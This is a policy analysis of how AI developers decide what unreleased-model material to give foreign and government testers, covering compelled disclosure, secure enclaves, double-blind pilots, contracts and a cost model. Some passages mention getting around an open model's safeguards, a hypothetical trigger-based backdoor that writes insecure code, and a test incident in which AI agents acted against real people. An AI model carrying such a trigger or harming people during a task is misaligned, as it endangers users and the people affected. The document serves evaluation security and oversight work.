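### Rival explanations

Three decisions by Anthropic help distinguish between the possible explanations: it excluded Chinese-owned firms in 2025, gave UK AISI the first Mythos before any EU body, and did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1. For each decision, the table shows whether one would have expected it from each explanation alone.

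| Explanation | Chinese-owned firms barred | UK AISI before EU bodies | UK AISI left out in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to compel | Yes | No | No |
| Alliance or rivalry | Yes | Partly | No |
| Independent courts | Yes | No | No |
| Testing skill | No | Yes | No |
| Approval from the developer's government | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Commercial interest | Partly | No | Perhaps |

Anthropic admitted British testers before EU testers. A developer concerned mainly with compelled disclosure under surveillance law would have gone to ENISA first, because the EU has no counterpart to GCHQ.

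Britain and the EU, unlike China, have independent courts, which is a sound reason to worry less about a private tester in London than one in Beijing. But this cannot explain developers' confidence in UK AISI, because a transfer under section 19 needs no court's approval. The EU's independent courts also did not speed up ENISA's access.

Alliances explain the exclusion of China well, but they explain less well why allies were treated differently from one another. Britain has a closer intelligence relationship with the United States than the EU does, which may have helped UK AISI in April. But most EU countries are also American allies through NATO, and they waited until September. Britain was also left out of Mythos 5.1 despite its alliance with the United States.

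Skill better explains the British lead. UK AISI had been testing unreleased models for about two years before Mythos, and Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its findings help developers fix their safeguards before a launch. ENISA had less experience testing AI models, and the EU had to set up suitable security arrangements before it could use Mythos.

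The same reasoning explains why developers accepted METR and Apollo, which have no classified knowledge or legal powers to offer. It does not explain the exclusion of Chinese testers, because Anthropic's ownership rule applies to them regardless of skill, and Anthropic did not cite a lack of skill as a reason for the rule.

The American government's wishes best explain the interruption in September, since UK AISI was just as skilled then as in April. They may also have contributed to the EU's wait, because Anthropic reportedly sought clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access. They don't explain the 2025 ownership rule in the same way, because Anthropic seems to have adopted it by choice, nine months before the Commerce Department's directive. Even so, the company's list of countries followed Washington's view of which were adversaries.

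Commercial motives are harder to isolate because a developer can have commercial reasons both to grant access and to refuse it. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to satisfy the EU, yet Anthropic kept EU bodies waiting. Excluding Chinese-owned firms reduced Anthropic's revenue but also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train on its models' answers. In September it may have held back Mythos 5.1 partly because another government shutdown would have been expensive.

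The three decisions have different explanations. Most plausibly, rivalry between the United States and China determines whom American developers exclude altogether, while skill and the US government's approval determine when friendly governments get access. Laws that compel disclosure may affect how much a developer gives each tester, but those terms are mostly private.

### Western tests of Chinese models

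Western governments have tested Chinese models without needing the developers' permission, because Chinese developers often publish the weights. In its 2025 tests of DeepSeek models, CAISI found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In a NIST statement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A Chinese developer might well have refused a tester whose minister spoke in those terms, but DeepSeek could not prevent the tests because it had already published its weights.

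In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It then repeated one of DeepSeek's own published tests and got the same result, which made a setup mistake unlikely. Across 16 sets of tests and 35 models, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

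DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed level with American models released only about two months before it. CAISI got a different result partly because it used non-public tests. In one of these, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI also protected its records by running the weights itself. If it had sent its questions to DeepSeek's online service, the company could have trained its next model on them, and Chinese officials could have demanded the company's logs. A Western tester examining a Chinese model therefore also has reason to worry about compelled disclosure, but can largely avoid that risk by downloading the weights.

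Other tests have covered safeguards and political censorship:

- Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic, NIST found.
- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, appeared to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

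In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, in which models tried to build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

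Testers can overlook a problem even when they have the model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For instance, a model might write less secure code only when a request mentions a particular organisation, and a tester who did not try that name would miss the flaw.

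Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that security partners vetted by Z.ai evaluated the model during the delay. It is unclear whether any of them were foreign. Z.ai chose its testers before the release, as American developers do, but afterwards any government could run its own tests.

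Chinese testers can do the same with American models whose weights are public, such as Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The ownership rule does not prevent this, because a tester with a copy of the weights needs no account. But Anthropic does not publish the weights of its leading models, and OpenAI does not publish those of Astra, so a Chinese tester that wants to study these models before release needs the developer's permission.

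## Deciding whether to share, restrict or refuse

Leading developers have given unreleased models to testers in Britain and the United States, although both governments can compel disclosure. A developer considering a new tester therefore mostly needs to decide what that tester should receive. Once it has confirmed that its own government permits the access, it can work through five steps in order:

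1. List everything the tester would hold during and after the test.
2. Trace everyone a government could order to produce it.
3. Estimate what the government would gain beyond what the public release or its own efforts would give it.
4. Reduce what the tester holds.
5. Decide whether to share, restrict or refuse each item that remains.

A developer that starts with the fifth step is likely to refuse too much, because it does not yet know which items cause the problem.

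### Listing the record and tracing its holders

The list should include copies. In the running example, the 12 vulnerabilities might appear in the tester's report, in an email to the developer, in an internal list of open issues and in last night's backup. The developer should note who has each copy, who can decrypt it and when the tester will delete it.

For each holder, the developer then asks whom the law binds, what the government can demand, who authorises the demand and whether the holder may disclose it. The holders include the tester's parent company, cloud host and email service. The tester can supply much of this information. The EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, suggests a questionnaire for companies abroad that receive personal data. Each company lists the laws that could force it to disclose the data, the requests it has received over a set period, and any legal ban on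 answering these questions. A model tester could complete a similar form.

A tester's report that it has received no orders under intelligence or surveillance laws is weak reassurance, because the tester may be new or the law may forbid it to disclose them. The European Commission's standard contractual clauses for personal data address the same problem by allowing companies to rely on a lack of past requests only if other objective evidence supports it, such as court rulings or reports by oversight bodies.

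### What the government would gain

After the public release, a government can open an account and produce most ordinary transcripts itself, and its experts would rediscover some of the flaws. If they would have found 9 of the 12 flaws in the test record within a week of the launch, the record gives them three extra flaws and a week's lead on the other nine. The developer has to guess these numbers, but it can draw on experience, such as how often two testers have independently reported the same flaw.

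If the developer fixes all 12 flaws before the launch, a list taken a month earlier is useful mainly as a hint about related flaws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix the flaws they find before they publish. That delay keeps the flaws from the public, but a government could still order the tester to hand over its findings in the meantime.

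Some items would give a government much more than the public release does:

- dangerous answers from a safeguard-reduced model
- flaws the model found in other companies' software, which an agency could exploit at once
- the developer's confidential safety document

The gain also depends on which government is asking. American prosecutors gain little by getting the safety document from a tester in Paris, because they could demand it directly from an American developer, whereas the Chinese government could not.

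### Reducing what the tester keeps

Testing on the developer's premises keeps the files on the developer's machines. A foreign order to the tester would then cover little more than its notes. However, if the access agreement entitles the tester to copies on request, an American court might decide that the tester controls the originals. Officials may also be able to question the testers about what they remember once they return home.

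Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) described on-site testing as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. Developers have since become more open to it. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development.

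Embedded evaluators don't need to keep any files outside the developer's offices, but they learn far more than visiting testers do. A government that ordered an evaluator to hand over documents might get almost nothing, but if its officials could question the evaluator, they might learn how the developer trains and monitors its models. Embedding is therefore more suitable for testers whose governments can demand only records than for those whose governments can demand active help.

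Interface-only access keeps the weights from the tester, but the tester can still save the model's answers or photograph the screen. The developer can limit this copying by blocking downloads and issuing a login that expires each evening. The EDPB warns that remote viewing can expose data as much as sending a file does.

If the tester keeps no data after the test, authorities cannot use a later order to collect any from it. Deletion fails if the order comes first, if a backup survives or if a host has already preserved the account for investigators. Local law may also forbid deletion, and the standard contractual clauses provide for that possibility. Once the transcripts are deleted, nobody can recheck a disputed result. The developer could keep a copy of the transcripts for that purpose, but the tester would have to trust the developer not to alter them.

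The developer can also hold the encryption keys, so that the tester stores encrypted files and can open each one only when the developer's server releases its key. Officials who serve an order at night or after the test then get nothing readable. During a working session, however, they could copy the open files or tell the tester to open more. The server would log each key request, so a sudden request for all 5,000 transcripts might alert the developer even if the tester could not lawfully explain it.

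Another approach is to let the tester take home results, such as "the model completed 14 of 40 attack tasks", while the transcripts stay with the developer. A government that obtained the results would learn what the model can do but not how to make it do so. This protection fails if the tester's report includes working examples, as reports on safeguards often must.

The developer should agree in advance with a government tester what the summary will contain. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI: helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems. A ban on telling ministers anything would defeat the first purpose, but ministers rarely need a working attack prompt.

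The developer could also divide the raw material between testers in different countries so that no single share is useful on its own. The EDPB accepts a version of this for personal data, provided that the governments do not pool what they collect and that no one government has power over all the holders. Dividing the 12 vulnerabilities between London and California would fail the first condition, because British and American intelligence agencies share information closely.

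Vetted staff are less likely to sell a document or lose a laptop. But vetting does not protect against a lawful order to hand over information, because an honest employee is more likely to obey it. If the tester's government grants the security clearances, vetting may give staff closer ties to the agencies that worry the developer.

Hiring a tester in a third country helps only if doing so avoids the legal exposure. A tester with a Chinese parent company or an American cloud host would still be exposed to Chinese or American law, as well as to the third country's own laws. Some countries protect information held by lawyers or doctors from government access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts such protection if it also covers passwords and encryption keys, and if the recipient does not use a host from which the authorities could obtain the information. Model testers generally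 have no comparable privilege.

### Secure enclaves and the double-blind pilots

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted even while the computer is working on it, so the company running the machine cannot read the data. The chip can also prove what software the enclave is running by signing a digital fingerprint of that software with a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built in. Each party checks the fingerprint before sending anything.

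In a double-blind evaluation, a tester can run prompts on a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the prompts. The developer sends the weights into the enclave, the tester sends the prompts, and both approve the code that will run. The enclave then runs the prompts through the model, sends the results to whichever party the two have chosen, and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret test questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the material and compute the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic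 could see AISI's evaluation code, so the arrangement did not hide the test's design.

Two pilots announced in August 2026 tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using confidential material on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented them as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. In one, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the non-profit institute AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

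Both evaluations ran in Google's cloud, and the AVERI test used a single NVIDIA H100 processor. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the software's maker, OpenMined, confirms that the testers could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilots are evidence that the arrangement works, but not that it finds dangerous behaviour well.

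The secrecy also had gaps. Google did not have time to rewrite all its code with open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof of what software was running. The testers therefore had to trust Google more than they would have to with a finished version of the system.

The pilots were not designed to prevent compelled disclosure. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so a court could have ordered AVERI to produce any answers it kept. The enclave protected Google's weights, but a tester with interface-only access would not have held them.

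A double-blind test could make disclosure to a government more harmful. The developer cannot see the prompts, so it learns of the 12 vulnerabilities only when the tester reports them. If a secret order forced the tester to disclose them before then, the government would know about flaws that the developer did not. The access agreement should therefore require the tester to report each flaw to the developer immediately.

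An enclave would give more protection if it graded the answers itself and released only scores. A government that ordered the tester to hand over its data would then get only the prompts and scores. But testers could no longer read the answers, which is often how they notice unexpected behaviour.

Enclaves also have hardware weaknesses. TEE.fail, an attack discussed in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), defeats the latest protections from three chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the operating system and about three minutes of physical access to fit a small device between a memory chip and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a fundamental secret from one older line of AMD server chips.

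A government that can order a data centre to admit its technicians could get the three minutes needed for an attack. A developer should therefore avoid putting its weights in an enclave in the tester's country, because one successful attack could give the attacker the whole model. The enclave's protection also depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not working together against the user. In the AVERI pilot, those companies were Google, Intel and NVIDIA, all of them American, which would concern a French developer worried about the US government.

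The largest models need many processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that encrypts the links between several processors, and Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. For now, enclaves are most useful when a tester has secret prompts or needs to run the weights itself. A developer that only wants to keep transcripts from a foreign government can more simply store them on its own servers.

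### What a contract can and cannot do

A contract cannot override a statute, so a clause that promises to notify the developer has no effect under a secrecy order. Some contractual duties are still useful within those limits. Under the standard contractual clauses, a company that receives a government request for personal data must notify the sender of the data, or try to obtain a waiver if the law forbids notice. It must also examine whether the request is lawful and, if there are reasonable grounds, challenge it and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. If the company has to disclose data, it must disclose the minimum. A developer could copy these duties into an access agreement that covers technical secrets.

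The EDPB points out that a duty to challenge an order helps only if local courts offer an effective way to challenge it and the challenge suspends the order. Without suspension, the agency might read the files long before the tester wins its case. Notice can prevent the first loss only if it reaches the developer before the government sees the data. Late notice would still let the developer fix any remaining flaws and stop sending new material.

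Some contracts try to get around secrecy rules with a "warrant canary", a signed message that the tester publishes at least once a day to say it has received no order. If the messages stop, the developer assumes that an order has arrived. The method fails if the law forbids even this indirect signal or forces the tester to keep publishing false messages. The EDPB suggests requiring several people's signatures or having someone outside the country issue the message. It is unclear whether stopping the messages would itself break British or Chinese secrecy rules.

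Clauses on how the tester handles records are more reliable, because the tester carries them out before any order is issued. The tester can promise to delete transcripts after seven days, avoid certain cloud hosts and never download the safety document. A ban on voluntary sharing is also useful in most countries, though Britain's section 19 gateway probably overrides it for disclosures to the intelligence services.

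### Three arrangements for the same test

Suppose a private foreign tester finds the usual 12 vulnerabilities, and its government serves an order when the developer has fixed nine of them. The developer could have chosen one of three arrangements:

- Full record: the tester keeps all 5,000 transcripts, its notes on the 12 vulnerabilities and the safety document.
- Interface only: the tester reads the document on screen and keeps five transcripts for each unfixed flaw, deleting them and its notes when the developer fixes the flaw.
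- On site: the tester's staff work at the developer's offices and take home only a summary of the scores.

| Arrangement | Transcripts obtained | Vulnerabilities obtained | Still unfixed | Safety document obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 5,000 | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| Interface only | 15 | 3 | 3 | No |
| On site | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The interface-only arrangement keeps the document and almost all the transcripts from the government, but the government still gets the same three working flaws. To prevent this, the developer would have to fix the flaws faster or keep the notes about them on its own systems.

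The table covers only what is on file. If the law also lets officials question the staff, someone who worked on site might describe two of the three unfixed flaws from memory. An agency could ask for this under China's general duty to assist. An American grand jury could also summon a witness, but only in a criminal investigation.

### A worked calculation

All the figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose fixing a flaw before launch is worth $500,000 to the developer. The tester would find 12 flaws, but the developer's own team would have found four of them anyway. The test is therefore worth 8 × $500,000, or $4 million.

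Suppose the added harm would be $50 million if a foreign government obtained the whole record, with $30 million of that due to the safety document. With a 2% chance of disclosure, the expected harm is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. Sharing everything leaves a net benefit of $3 million.

The developer could instead withhold the document. The tester would then find only six flaws that the developer's team would have missed, worth $3 million, but the possible harm would fall to $20 million. The table shows the net benefit of each choice in millions of dollars.

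| Chance of disclosure | Share everything | Withhold the document | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The best choice depends mainly on the chance of disclosure. Sharing everything is best below about 3.3%, withholding the document from there to 15%, and refusing above 15%. The other inputs matter less unless they are badly wrong. At a 2% chance, the total harm would have to exceed $200 million before sharing everything became worse than refusing. But if the developer's team would have found every flaw itself, the test would be worth nothing and even a small risk would justify refusal.

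Nobody appears to have published figures on how often governments order model testers to disclose their records, so a developer may be unable to tell a 2% chance from a 10% one. Withholding the document is then the sensible choice, because it costs the developer $0.4 million compared with full sharing if the chance is 2%, but saves it $2 million if the chance is 10%.

An average can also obscure a rare but disastrous outcome. If some transcripts contain workable advice on making a biological weapon, the developer should keep them out of the tester's files even if the calculation supports sharing them, because the public would bear most of the harm.

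The estimate should cover only what a government might compel. Theft and accidents need their own estimate, for domestic testers as well as foreign ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident the institute had reported in August, when AI agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people. A developer could not have foreseen this incident by studying British surveillance law. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

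### Common mistakes

Developers can make the mistake of citing a law without showing that it applies to the tester. Citing Section 702 alone is not enough to justify refusing an evaluator in California. The developer would need to explain why the evaluator or its host counts as a service provider, which people's communications the agencies could target, and how the power still applies after the June lapse. If it cannot, it may be refusing because of the law's reputation.

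Developers can also easily overlook a tester's cloud host when they examine the tester. They make the opposite mistake if they refuse a tester because of its host while storing their own copy of the same files with that company.

A developer should ask who can obtain the testing records and what pressure a government could legally put on them, rather than rely on nationality. For example, it would turn away the safer tester if it rejected a British university because one researcher is Chinese but accepted a London evaluator whose parent company in Beijing can open its files.

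Finally, a developer may refuse all access when only one item is sensitive. In the calculation, the safety document accounted for $30 million of the $50 million in possible harm, and the tester could still find useful flaws without it. The developer could tell the tester, "We will not send the safety document while your cloud host can read it, but you can start testing on Monday." The tester would then know what to change if it wanted the document.
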